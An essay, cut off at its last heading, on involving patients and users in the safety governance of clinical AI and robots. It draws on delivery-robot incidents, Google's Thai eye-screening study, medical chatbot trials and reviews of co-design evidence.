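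HEAL-AI's *Resources* lists sample reports on three tools: one that helps radiologists write up scans, one that summarises clinic visits, and one that drafts appeals when an insurer refuses to pay. Many hospital AI tools can harm patients without touching them. A weak appeal letter, for example, could leave a patient without treatment.

It is harder to find out what the panel has changed. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* reports that patients are reshaping decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, but does not identify a recommendation or the deployment it altered. HEAL-AI says its assessments sometimes help the hospital refuse a tool, but does not attribute any refusal to the panel. Overnight blood draws are still a good example of what patients could add, because patients remember being woken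 for them, while a doctor may see only the morning results.

The published evaluation, *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026), concludes that involving patients is feasible and valuable, and reports that it did not delay the assessments. Two of the four authors are patients on the panel and the other two run the laboratory, so all four have reason to favour the panel. The hospital also helped to fund the work. The authors are well placed to judge whether the panel is feasible, but an outsider would need to compare reports written with and without patients to judge how much it adds.

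Stanford Law School quotes the view that panel members with long experience of the hospital can point out problems in the workflows where AI will operate. But *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* warns that recruiting from advocacy communities favours patients who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already have good access to care. A panel drawn from hospital volunteers could have the same bias. Singapore's guidelines on health AI, which that paper examines, call for every stakeholder's involvement without specifying who should represent patients.

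*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes an advisory board of patients and community members at Mayo Clinic that has written its own framework for judging AI projects. Patients at Britain's AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare come closer to sharing decisions than those at Stanford do. They sit on the committee that oversees proposals to develop and deploy AI, as two of them explain in a post for Understanding Patient Data.

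Patients who sit on a committee may still have little influence. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, a study of a hospital in Québec, cites earlier research showing that influence depends on such things as a clear role, access to information and the authority to decide. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* adds that patients' advice needs a defined route to a body responsible for acting on it. Stanford has such a route before a system is deployed. The same paper notes that most guidance concerns patients who help design a system, and that researchers have paid much less attention to those who help oversee one already in use.

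### What to reopen after release

When users agree to a safety constraint, they rely on assumptions that a later change can make false. If that happens, they need a chance to reconsider.

| Change | Assumption that may fail | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | Staff know which mistakes to expect | Staff who respond to its alarms |
| The hospital introduces it on another ward | Enough alarms are true for nurses to answer them | Nurses and patients on that ward |
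| A different group starts to use it | Users can hear its questions and reach its controls | People from the new group |
| A user's condition progresses | The user can still understand a question and stop the robot | The user, and then the carer |

A retrained model can be better on average and still create a new danger. Suppose the old version of a hospital alarm missed 12 of 100 emergencies and the new one misses 8. Five of those 8 might be breathing emergencies that the old version would have caught. Nurses who had learned to trust the alarm for breathing problems could no longer do so safely, and they couldn't tell this from its overall accuracy. Before the update, the developer should therefore show staff a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

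Moving a tool to a new ward can cause problems even if the software stays the same. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of patients who deteriorate and also sounds for 10% of those who don't. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it gives 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are true. On a ward where only 20 of 1,000 deteriorate, it gives 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% are true. Nurses on the second ward are more likely to start ignoring it, and they might prefer a higher threshold or no alarm.

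A progressive illness changes the user more slowly, so a fixed review date may miss the point when the safety constraints need to change. Someone with motor neurone disease might be able to stop a feeding robot by voice in January but not in June. It is safer to agree on the next control, such as a cheek-operated switch, while they can still speak. Similarly, a person with early dementia can explain in advance when they would want the home robot to override a later refusal. The team should ask again after a hospital stay, a new diagnosis or a fall, because any of these could change the answer.

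Regulators have started to let manufacturers plan updates in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to an AI model, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they could bring. It can then make those changes without a new application. The AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that the supplier planned and had assessed at the start. These arrangements allow faster repairs, but they also mean users may have to be involved when the manufacturer writes the plan. A plan could, for example, require the manufacturer to consult nurses before any update that raises the number of alarms by more than 10%.

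### Reports from users

Users often notice a problem before the manufacturer does, but reporting laws concentrate on severe harm. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within ten working days. Patients may report them voluntarily. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious incidents, and governments must encourage patients and health professionals to report them too. If a home robot called an ambulance against its user's wishes, the user might consider it a serious failure, but it would probably never appear in these reports.

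A team therefore needs its own reporting system with a lower threshold. For the home robot, the user could press a button or say "that was wrong", and the robot would save its software version and the last few minutes of sensor data. Someone would ring the user the next day to ask what they had expected. The robot may not recognise a visitor's complaint as a command. Carers and visitors therefore also need a way to report problems, though a phone number printed on the robot would be enough.

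The team should tell people what it did with their reports, because they will probably stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. It also needs to decide who is responsible when a report reveals harm. The patients, professionals and developers whom Benda and colleagues interviewed were unsure who is accountable when an AI recommendation turns out badly. The researchers recommend that developers, professionals and institutions share the responsibility. Sharing it makes sense for compensation, but one named person should have the power to switch the system off when a problem is urgent.

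A low number of reports does not prove that a system is safe, because someone who found a robot frightening may have put it in a cupboard without telling anyone.

### Regular reviews and who may change a limit

Scheduled reviews can find such people. The team could hold the first a month after installation and then one every six months, inviting both current and former users. It should bring figures, such as how many alarms were false and how often users overrode the robot. Kaiser Permanente (2025), a large US health system, notes that a tool that works today may not work in a few years as technology, care and patients' preferences change. Stanford Health Care already reviews whether tools keep performing well, with advice from its Patient and Family Advisory Council.

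The team must also decide in advance who can change what. This invented example covers the home robot.

| Change | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Make the robot's voice louder | The user | None |
| Let the robot wait longer after a refusal, within a safe range | The user | A carer can explain the risks but cannot block it |
| Widen that range | The manufacturer | A new hazard analysis, with users taking part |
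| Let someone switch off calls for unresponsive people | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Pause a dangerous function | The manufacturer or the care service | Tell users at once and hold a review within two weeks |

An emergency pause has to be quick, but even that can be dangerous. If the manufacturer disables fall detection because of false alarms, a user who has put away their old pendant will have no alarm. The manufacturer should therefore ask what people will do while a function is off.

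The record of each change should include the old limit, the new one, the reason for the change and who agreed to it. Otherwise, an engineer who joins the company three years later may shorten the robot's waiting time without knowing that users had insisted on the longer wait.

### Whether patients need rights of their own

All these arrangements protect patients as a group. Some philosophers and patients' organisations think each patient also needs the right to consent to the use of AI, to refuse it, or to have a human check its conclusions.

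The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and patients may reasonably worry about AI's long-term effect on health care. In later work, Ploug and colleagues argued that patients need individual rights, such as a right to a second opinion, in addition to risk-based regulation like the AI Act. A regulator can approve a tool that is safe enough on average, but a patient may belong to a group for which it works badly, or may weigh its risks differently.

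TechTarget's *How primary care can implement patient-centered AI policy* reports on interviews in New York City and rural West Virginia for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. Patients wanted doctors to tell them when they use AI and ask for consent, and to give them this information at several points so they could ask questions. *From E-Patients to AI Patients* recommends a list of seven AI rights drawn up by the Light Collective, a patients' organisation.

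European law does little to keep users involved. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including those based on emergency triage systems, but not of most diagnoses made with AI medical devices. Data protection law limits decisions that a computer makes alone, so it usually does not help patients when a doctor signs off the result.

The opposing argument is that individual rights place too great a burden on patients. Few people can judge from a short notice whether a sepsis alarm is accurate, and a hospital that uses dozens of tools would have to hand out dozens of notices. Mello and Stanford colleagues offer a compromise in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). According to the summary in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the duty to tell a patient depends on how much physical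 harm the tool could do and how much the patient could do with the information. A patient can ask a doctor to turn off a program that records their conversation, but can hardly opt out of one that sorts the queue of scans for the whole hospital. Under the framework, organisations should be open about their use of AI and involve patients in governing it, even when they have no duty to notify each patient.

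Notices can also benefit the hospital more than the patient. The bioethicists Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London titled an editorial on this debate *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. A hospital should not be able to use a poorly tested tool just because patients signed a form.

In March 2026 Belgium's National High Council for Persons with Disabilities warned that patients lack robust legal protection from the risks of medical AI. But the measures reported by The Brussels Times mostly apply to whole systems: central validation of medical AI, compulsory bias tests, staff training and health-specific rules. The council wants care to remain "human-to-human", but the reported measures include no right to refuse AI or obtain a second opinion. Its clearest concern about individual choice is that the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for exchanging medical records, will undermine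 consent to data sharing. The scheme lets people opt out of having their data reused for purposes such as research, but does not require their permission first.

A right to a second opinion is a weak way of making the system safer. Suppose a program misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and a doctor who looks at the same scans independently would catch 80 of those 100. If 5% of patients ask for a second opinion, and those with missed cancers are no more likely to ask than others, the doctor will find four of the missed cancers. A doctor who checks every scan will find all 80, though at much greater cost and with more false alarms. The right is still valuable to patients who have reason to doubt a result, and the hospital could also use refusals and requests for second opinions to notice that something is wrong.

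Individual rights offer bystanders much less. A pedestrian cannot get a second opinion before a delivery robot stops or keeps going, and can opt out of encountering it only by staying off the pavement.

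## Failures that users found and developers missed

Developers test for the dangers they can imagine, which depend partly on their own bodies, skills and surroundings. An engineer who can step onto a kerb may not realise that a robot blocking a kerb ramp can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. People who differ from the developers may reveal such a failure in a design session or field trial. Otherwise it may be discovered only after release, when someone has already been hurt.

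### A blocked ramp in Pittsburgh

In October 2019, Starship Technologies was testing delivery robots about 60 cm tall near the University of Pittsburgh. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a robot waiting on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), the university announced it was pausing the tests less than two hours after she described the incident on Twitter.

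Starship apologised. Its spokesman said that the robots should wait behind the ramp, and that an error in the map of that junction had made this one stop in the wrong place. The company corrected the map and began to review other junctions. It also said that its footage showed Ackerman had been able to reach the pavement, according to The Spoon's *Starship's robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident*. In her own account, quoted in Girma (2020), she climbed the kerb beside the ramp in a panic, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway. Both statements can be true, but someone who watched the footage without knowing the risk of climbing a kerb in a wheelchair could easily have concluded that she was never in danger.

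Starship had therefore already thought of the hazard and had a sensible constraint, but Ackerman discovered that a robot had broken it. Other wheelchair users also had complaints. Earlier that day, Heather Tomko had been unable to get past a robot in the middle of a pavement, and a mapping error at one junction does not explain that. Alisa Grishman told the news site TribLive that she had once been stuck behind a robot on a kerb ramp for three cycles of the traffic lights. Starship did not answer TribLive's question about how many complaints it had received.

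The company said it had tested its robots with three British disability organisations. Two of them, Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute of Blind People, mainly represent people with sight loss, whose needs may differ from those of wheelchair users. Girma, who is deafblind, also had trouble with a delivery robot. She describes waiting with her guide dog for it to roll away, but it stayed where it was.

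The Pittsburgh tests resumed after Starship changed its maps to leave extra space at crossings, according to KDKA's *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*.

### Pilots with fewer than ten robots per city

In 2021 Pittsburgh tried robots from another company, the start-up Kiwibot, which also ran pilots in Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County. The robots completed 3,000 trips with no reported pedestrian safety incidents (Carey, *Pilot results*, 2022). In Streetsblog California's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* (2022), Nico Larco, who co-wrote the report on the pilots, cautioned that a larger fleet or a denser district might bring different problems. Each city had fewer than ten robots, and some of their usual routes had very few people on them.

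The fault Ackerman met can appear only when a robot reaches a ramp just as a wheelchair user needs it, so the 3,000 pilot trips may have included few chances to find it. If such a meeting happened on one trip in 100, the pilots included 30 of them, and a fault that occurred in one meeting in 30 would have had a 36% chance of never appearing.

The Pittsburgh pilot also left out the most difficult streets, because cracked pavements, overgrown bushes and parked cars kept the robots out of a key neighbourhood. Wheelchair users have the least room to get round a robot on pavements like these, so the pilot did not test the robots where the danger was probably greatest.

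Some failures also require more than one robot. Ten robots in the same district form 45 pairs that could meet and block a pavement, while 100 robots form 4,950. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who had worked on the pilots, says in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that she later saw two robots in Miami block each other's way until one had to back out.

### Hazards that wheelchair users foresaw

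Interviews can reveal hazards before developers deploy a large fleet. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, 12 of whom used wheelchairs. They showed participants pictures and videos of delivery robots and asked how they would react to different sizes, speeds and movements.

Three participants who use wheelchairs pointed out that a robot stopping to let them pass might block their path, even though engineers usually consider stopping safe. They would have to steer around it, which takes time and physical effort in a manual wheelchair. A constraint such as "the robot must stop when a person is near" could therefore cause the obstruction it is meant to prevent. A better constraint would also specify how much clear width the robot must leave.

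Participants said they could not simply go round a robot, because someone who leaves the pavement may be unable to get back onto it. One man said his wheelchair could sink into wet grass. Large robots would take up too much room, but a wheelchair user might not notice a small one until it was close. Fourteen of the 15 participants reacted negatively to a picture of several robots on a pavement. Two said they would hesitate to pass between the robots because it was hard to judge whether the gap was wide enough and what the robots would do next.

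Han and colleagues also interviewed eight robotics practitioners, four from industry and four from universities. Their answers suggest that developers sometimes miss such problems for reasons other than ignorance. One engineer's company prioritised features that affected many people and took little effort, which put accessibility near the bottom of the list. A product manager said that many start-ups would run out of money before building their first robot if they did all the proper compliance work. The practitioners also had ideas for constraints. One suggested that robots change route when they detect someone approaching a kerb ramp, and that cities limit the number of robots on a road.

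The researchers then held four workshops, each with one disabled person and one roboticist. The pairs designed robots that would carry a person's belongings, fetch groceries, guide people across roads and clear snow. A wheelchair user objected that the grocery robot's wide base would block the way, so the pair built the robot into a shopping trolley. Another pair realised that their snowplough would be hard to see in snow, so they changed its colour and added lights.

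These were changes to drawings, and the study reports no changes to the delivery robots already on the streets. The workshops asked people to imagine robots that put accessibility first, which may be why they produced designs for new robots instead of repairs to existing ones. All the sessions took place by video call, so participants described what they expected to do around a robot without having one in front of them.

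### What larger fleets revealed

Delivery robots later operated on a larger scale in Chicago, where Coco Robotics started in late 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city. That September, ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) showed several of Coco's robots blocking a pavement together, much as the people in the 2024 interviews had feared.

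Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, had started a petition to pause the programme, with a form for reporting incidents. The form had collected over 350 reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). The petition had also become better known in those five months, so the increase does not necessarily mean the robots became more dangerous. People who sign a petition against robots are more likely than others to report a minor nuisance, and nobody seems to have checked all the reports.

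Official figures can also undercount incidents. In Philadelphia, a robot weighing about 150 pounds (68 kg) bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind and kept moving toward her. She had only a scratch, but she worried about children and people with impaired mobility. Reporting it took her about ten phone calls over half a day, and several of the offices she called did not know who was responsible. The state transport department said hers was the first such incident officially reported in Pennsylvania. Someone with less time or patience might have given up, leaving the official count dependent on the company's own report.

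Serious allegations can also take years to become public. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman sued Starship in 2026, alleging that a robot knocked her down in autumn 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant.

Trevor Thomas, who manages Santa Monica's delivery robot programme, told Next City that complaints are infrequent, although Coco has 50 to 100 robots there. He occasionally hears from someone whom a robot has "treated brusquely". This is evidence that a large fleet does not always cause many problems, but it comes from complaints to the city, while Chicago's 1,000 reports come from a campaign. A fair comparison would use the same reporting form in both cities, count incidents per mile, and ask a sample of wheelchair users what had happened to them, whether or not they had complained.

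The national evidence is just as uncertain. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* quotes an investment analyst's estimate that roughly 5,000 robots deliver in the United States, mostly without incident. It also describes robots that blocked ambulances, and people who kicked robots or tipped them over. Serve had expected vandalism and gave its robots round white eyes to make them look harmless. In a survey by the psychologist Lindsay Ouellette, one in five college students said they would consider aggression towards a delivery robot for $100. A tipped-over robot can also block the way for wheelchair users.

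### Crashes that pedestrians could not have predicted

In March 2026, two robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters within three days. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve said three sensors on its robot had failed at once. Coco said dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had decided to steer through the shelter. Vijay Kumar, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, explained that winter dirt makes glass easier for robots to detect, so rain that washes it clean can make a shelter more dangerous.

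A pedestrian could have told the companies that people sit behind a bus shelter's glass, but could not have foreseen three sensors failing at once. Engineers are better placed to find such a fault, by asking what could disable all the sensors together. Coco said its robots had completed more than a million miles of deliveries without a similar crash, so a few weeks of user trials would almost certainly have missed the fault. After the crashes, Serve made its robots slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one.

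### From complaints to local rules

Residents' complaints have had some effect on where delivery robots may go. In Chicago's 1st Ward, the local alderman asked residents whether delivery robot companies should expand. Nearly 83% of about 500 responses strongly opposed expansion, according to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. The alderman refused the expansion but let Coco keep its existing service in part of the ward. In California, Glendale's council voted 3–2 for a moratorium, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. It later approved a one-year pilot with two operators running 30 robots each, according to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*.

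A ban prevents harm without anyone having to identify the fault, but it also removes a service that some disabled people want. In the interviews by Han and colleagues, 80% of participants were interested in using delivery robots. A rule about the fault itself would be more precise, and Miami-Dade, one of the 2021 pilot sites, proposed one in 2026. The draft barred robots from obstructing kerb ramps and crossings, and required companies to report injuries within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026). County staff estimated that enforcement would need three new employees, costing about $252,000 a year. The plan stalled, leaving the county with no rule of its own to keep robots off the ramps seven years after Ackerman's tweet. It would have cost more than its fees brought in, which the county's code forbids, according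 to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026).

Toronto acted sooner because disabled residents had an established way to reach the council. The city's Accessibility Advisory Committee, which includes members of the public, asked councillors to restrict the robots. The council banned them from pavements in December 2021 (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*).

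### An eye-screening program in Thai clinics

Clinical AI can also work well in the laboratory but badly in clinics. Google developed a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye. In earlier tests, it had been about as accurate as specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand and published their findings in 2020.

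The program abstained when a photograph was not clear enough to grade, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%). Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, so many nurses had to take photographs in poor conditions. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. During one two-hour outage, a clinic screened only 100 people instead of its usual 200.

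Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph the program rejected had to see an eye specialist, often at another hospital. The nurses knew this could mean a long journey and time off work, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The developers had designed the program to avoid wrong grades, but had not given enough weight to what happened to patients when it gave no grade. The team later changed the rules so that a specialist looked at the rejected photographs first and referred only the patients who needed to be seen.

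The nurses could not have found every failure. If the program told someone with early eye disease that they were healthy, they would go home and might notice nothing for years. Specialists have to grade the same photographs independently to find such errors.

Interviews before installation might have revealed some of the practical problems. In 2022 Mark Sujan and colleagues published interviews with 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about the safety of healthcare AI, using the example of an AI-based infusion pump in intensive care. They concluded that safety work focuses too much on the technology and too little on the people and equipment around it. They also thought that developers needed to know more about existing safety standards, and that the effect of AI on the relationship between patients and clinicians deserved more attention. Such interviews can help a team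 identify possible problems, but not measure how often they will occur. For example, a Thai nurse could have told Google that her room was too bright, but she couldn't have predicted that the program would reject a fifth of the photographs.

### Doctors and members of the public test chatbots

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Crystal Chang and colleagues organised such a test of OpenAI's models and published the results in 2025. The 80 participants were clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. They wrote 376 prompts based on realistic medical situations, and six medically trained reviewers checked the answers for problems with safety, privacy, accuracy and bias.

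About 20% of the 1,504 answers were inappropriate. The rate was 26% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for the newer GPT-4, but 21.5% of the answers that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate with later models. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

Medical training helped the reviewers recognise answers that were fluent but wrong. It may also have kept them from noticing a different failure, because doctors know which symptoms to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied what happens when the user does not know this. In a randomised trial published in 2026, they gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants used either one of three chatbots or whatever help they would normally use at home.

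The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the comparison group, and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Some participants left out important details, and others received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer. The researchers also tested simulated patients in place of the participants, but these did not predict how real people would fail.

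The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or more confusedly. The trial also used models from 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions. Still, experts could not have run this test on themselves. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not establish which group finds more failures, but they suggest that a team needs clinicians to judge whether the advice is right and lay people to show whether users can obtain and follow it.

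### Disabled and non-disabled testers

Direct comparisons of disabled and non-disabled people testing the same assistive technology seem to be rare, and the results do not all favour disabled testers. In 2005 Jennifer Mankoff and colleagues compared ways of finding problems that web pages cause for blind people, using a laboratory study with blind users as the standard. Groups of web developers who tried the pages with a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud, found about half of the known problems, making this the most consistently successful alternative. Remote testing by blind people was one of the least effective.

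How a team collects people's observations can therefore matter as much as who the people are. A researcher in the laboratory can see someone struggle and ask why, but a person testing alone may not realize that they have missed something on a page. Even several developers together missed about half of the problems, so their result is also less impressive than it sounds.

The choice of measure can also hide differences between disabled and non-disabled users. In 2001 Andrew Sears and colleagues compared people with spinal cord injuries and people without disabilities who used the same dictation software. The two groups were equally productive, but they differed in how they used the software and how satisfied they were with it. A team that measured only productivity would have concluded that non-disabled volunteers were adequate proxies. A dictation error is a nuisance for someone who can fix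 it by typing, but someone who cannot type may have no other way to correct it. One user of the feeding robot had a similar problem because he or she could not give voice commands while chewing.

### Which failures users can reveal

Some failures are invisible to every individual user. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A Black patient whom the program passed over could not have known that a white patient with the same illnesses had a higher score. Researchers could see the pattern only by comparing the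 records of thousands of people.

The table gives the people most likely to reveal each type of failure, based on these cases.

| Failure type | Example | Who tends to reveal it | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily fit | A robot stops in the path of a wheelchair | People whose bodies or mobility aids differ from the developers' | Problems for people with other disabilities |
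| Workflow | Rejected photographs send patients on needless journeys | Nurses and other staff who do the work, and patients who bear the delays | Wrong results that look normal |
| Context | Several robots meet on a narrow pavement | Local residents and people who work there | How often it happens elsewhere |
| Misuse | Someone tips a robot over, or leaves a symptom out of a question to a chatbot | Lay people using the system without guidance, and bystanders | Attacks that need technical knowledge |
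| Statistical bias | A program underestimates how ill Black patients are | Analysts with data on many patients; the patients affected can suggest what to check | Whether one bad result is part of a pattern |
| Rare technical faults | Three sensors fail at once | Engineers who analyse faults and system records | The cause, and usually any sign of the fault before an accident |

A failure can belong to more than one row. In Pittsburgh, the map error was technical, but the harm depended on Ackerman using a wheelchair. Starship already knew where its robots should wait, so an engineer could have found the error by checking the waiting point at every ramp, but Ackerman found it because she needed to get out of the road.

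## Whether participation makes systems safer

Emily Ackerman found a robot on a kerb ramp, Starship corrected its map, and the next wheelchair user at that junction was presumably safer. The argument that participation improves safety depends on the same three steps: affected people name hazards that developers would otherwise miss, developers change the design, and fewer people get hurt. Any of these steps can fail. Developers may ignore a hazard or make a change that leaves someone worse off, as when a fix to the home robot's rules reduced protection for a person who refused help.

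| Claim | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Participants name hazards that developers miss | Many case studies and interviews | Hardly any study gave experts the same task and the same hours |
| Designs change as a result | Several well-documented projects, such as the feeding robot | Nobody knows which changes the developers would have made anyway |
| Fewer people are harmed | Very little, mostly from health services | The studies did not test safety constraints |

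The evidence is thin partly because participants often join late or not at all. *Meaningful patient and public involvement in digital health innovation, implementation and evaluation* (Baines, Bradwell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 433 articles and found that patients were most involved in the final stages, such as usability testing, when they could change little. A 2021 review of AI in mental health care, *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI‐assisted mental health care*, found patient involvement in only five of 144 articles.

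### Trials of co-designed health care

Health care is a good place to look for evidence about harm because researchers there routinely measure what happens to patients. In *Co-designing care for multimorbidity*, Sumner, Ng and colleagues (2024) searched for co-designed services and tools for adults with at least two long-term illnesses. They counted a project as co-designed only if patients, their advocates or their families worked with health professionals through several rounds of development and contributed at more than one stage. They therefore excluded projects that only asked patients about their problems at the start. Of 14,376 reports, 13 met the criteria, and only two of those gave results for health and well-being.

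One of the two was a randomised trial with 134 people in deprived areas of Scotland. The new service offered longer appointments, continuity of care and help with managing illness. After a year, only one measure, negative well-being, clearly favoured it. The other was a Dutch study of 1,933 older hospital patients, which compared groups without randomising them. Among frail patients, three measures favoured the new service: daily functioning, use of health care, and a combined measure of bad outcomes. Patients who were not frail did no better. In total, 4 of 17 outcomes favoured co-design over the control.

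Co-design did not necessarily fail on the other 13. The average difference favoured the new service in all nine results that Sumner and colleagues list from the Scottish trial. Eight of the differences were too uncertain to rule out no effect, which is unsurprising with 134 people.

The four favourable results are also weaker than they look. The Dutch combined measure included declining function and high use of health care, so it overlapped with the other two. The Dutch groups may have differed from the start. Even if the services had no effect, 17 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about one apparent difference by chance.

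Sumner and colleagues accepted either usual care or a service designed without patients as the control, which makes the results harder to interpret. When the control is usual care, a good result may come from the longer appointments, which doctors could have introduced without consulting anyone. A poor result may mean only that people with several illnesses are hard to help. *Effectiveness of interventions for the management of multimorbidity in primary care*, a review of services for such people in general, pooled 26 studies with 9,449 participants and found little significant benefit over usual care for most outcomes.

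None of the 17 outcomes measured whether a system respected a safety constraint. A hospital alarm could fail to sound for one patient in 1,000 without visibly changing average quality of life. Two of the 13 projects were more relevant. In one, British patients and professionals designed ways to make primary care safer, including automatic medicine reminders. In the other, patients helped design a virtual agent for people with lung disease. Neither project reported health outcomes. The review is therefore weak evidence either way on whether participation makes robots and clinical AI safer.

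### Fifty years of software projects

Researchers have studied user involvement in ordinary software for much longer than in robots or medical AI. *User involvement in software development and system success* covers 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Researchers reported that involvement contributed to a system's success in 59 of them (68%) and had the opposite effect in seven. The other 21 had uncertain results. This count gives small, careless studies the same weight as large, careful ones, and journals may prefer to publish positive results. In *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, Bano and Zowghi note that people had intuitively accepted the link for over four decades, although tests did not always support it. They also observe, in *Users' involvement in requirements engineering and system success*, that researchers have paid little attention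 to which phase of development benefits most.

Kujala's review, *User involvement*, reports generally positive effects, especially on users' satisfaction, and some evidence that users are a good source of requirements. The evidence about requirements is relevant to safety because a team cannot write a constraint for a need it does not know about. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety because people may be satisfied with an unreliable alarm if it has not yet failed.

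*User Involvement and MIS Success*, an early review of research on management information systems, concluded that flawed methods had left the benefits of involving users unproven. It recommended involving them mainly when a problem was unstructured or their acceptance was important. Setting limits for a care robot probably meets both conditions.

Recent digital health projects still have weak tests. *Examining Challenges to Co-Design Digital Health Interventions With End Users* (Duffy, Boroumandzad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 171 studies and identified testing problems in 113. Seventy-five studies had too few participants, 58 had participants who were not diverse enough, and in 23 the team had not designed or tested the product where people would use it. Sixty-five of the 171 studies involved ten people or fewer, and a group that small could easily miss a fault that affects one user in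 20.

Duffy and colleagues selected studies that discussed user involvement critically, so such problems may be more common in their sample than elsewhere. They also excluded randomised trials, so their results do not show whether co-designed products work better than others.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think organisations use participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, also warn that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, and that participation cannot solve every problem with AI. For example, a hospital could let patients choose the wording of an alert, then describe the whole alarm as co-designed, even though the patients never discussed the threshold that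 triggers it.

Neither group of critics wants developers to stop involving people. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise participation as work, which implies paying for it. The best protection against sham participation is to publish which decisions were open to participants and what they changed. That makes it harder to claim that people who only chose wording agreed to a safety threshold.

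Another objection is that volunteers are unrepresentative. Baines and colleagues found that projects often excluded people with mental health problems, limited literacy or no smartphone. How much this matters depends on what the team asks participants to do. A person does not have to be typical to reveal a hazard. If a wheelchair user shows that a robot blocks a ramp, the hazard is real even if she is a computer scientist who volunteers often. But if the team is setting an alarm threshold and wants to know how many false alarms patients would tolerate, unusually confident patients could give the wrong answer.

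Participants may also ask for things that are impossible, or that they would not use. Duffy and colleagues describe prototypes that health services could not adopt because of security or privacy policies, and a project whose users asked for a tutorial in interviews and then ignored it. AI makes participation harder. Rambach and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenges and Facilitation Approaches for the Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that participants need a basic understanding of AI, and that they often have to imagine how a system would behave because realistic prototypes are hard to build.

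An impossible request can still reveal a danger. Suppose a resident with slurred speech says the robot must always understand her. No engineer can promise that, but her request shows that she needs another way to answer, such as a button. The team should refuse the request as she put it, explain why, and write a constraint that addresses the danger behind it. Where people's requests may not match their behaviour, as with the tutorial, the team can watch them use a prototype before making the change permanent.

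The objection about cost and delay is stronger. Baines and colleagues list time and money among the most common barriers, and acknowledge that involvement can delay a product's launch, though it may prevent expensive mistakes later. Mello and colleagues report that Stanford's patient panel did not delay the hospital's assessments of AI tools, but those patients comment on tools that others have proposed, which takes much less time than helping to develop a robot. Even if participation works, a manufacturer could have spent the same money on more engineers or longer testing, and nobody seems to have compared these options.

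### Language models as stand-ins

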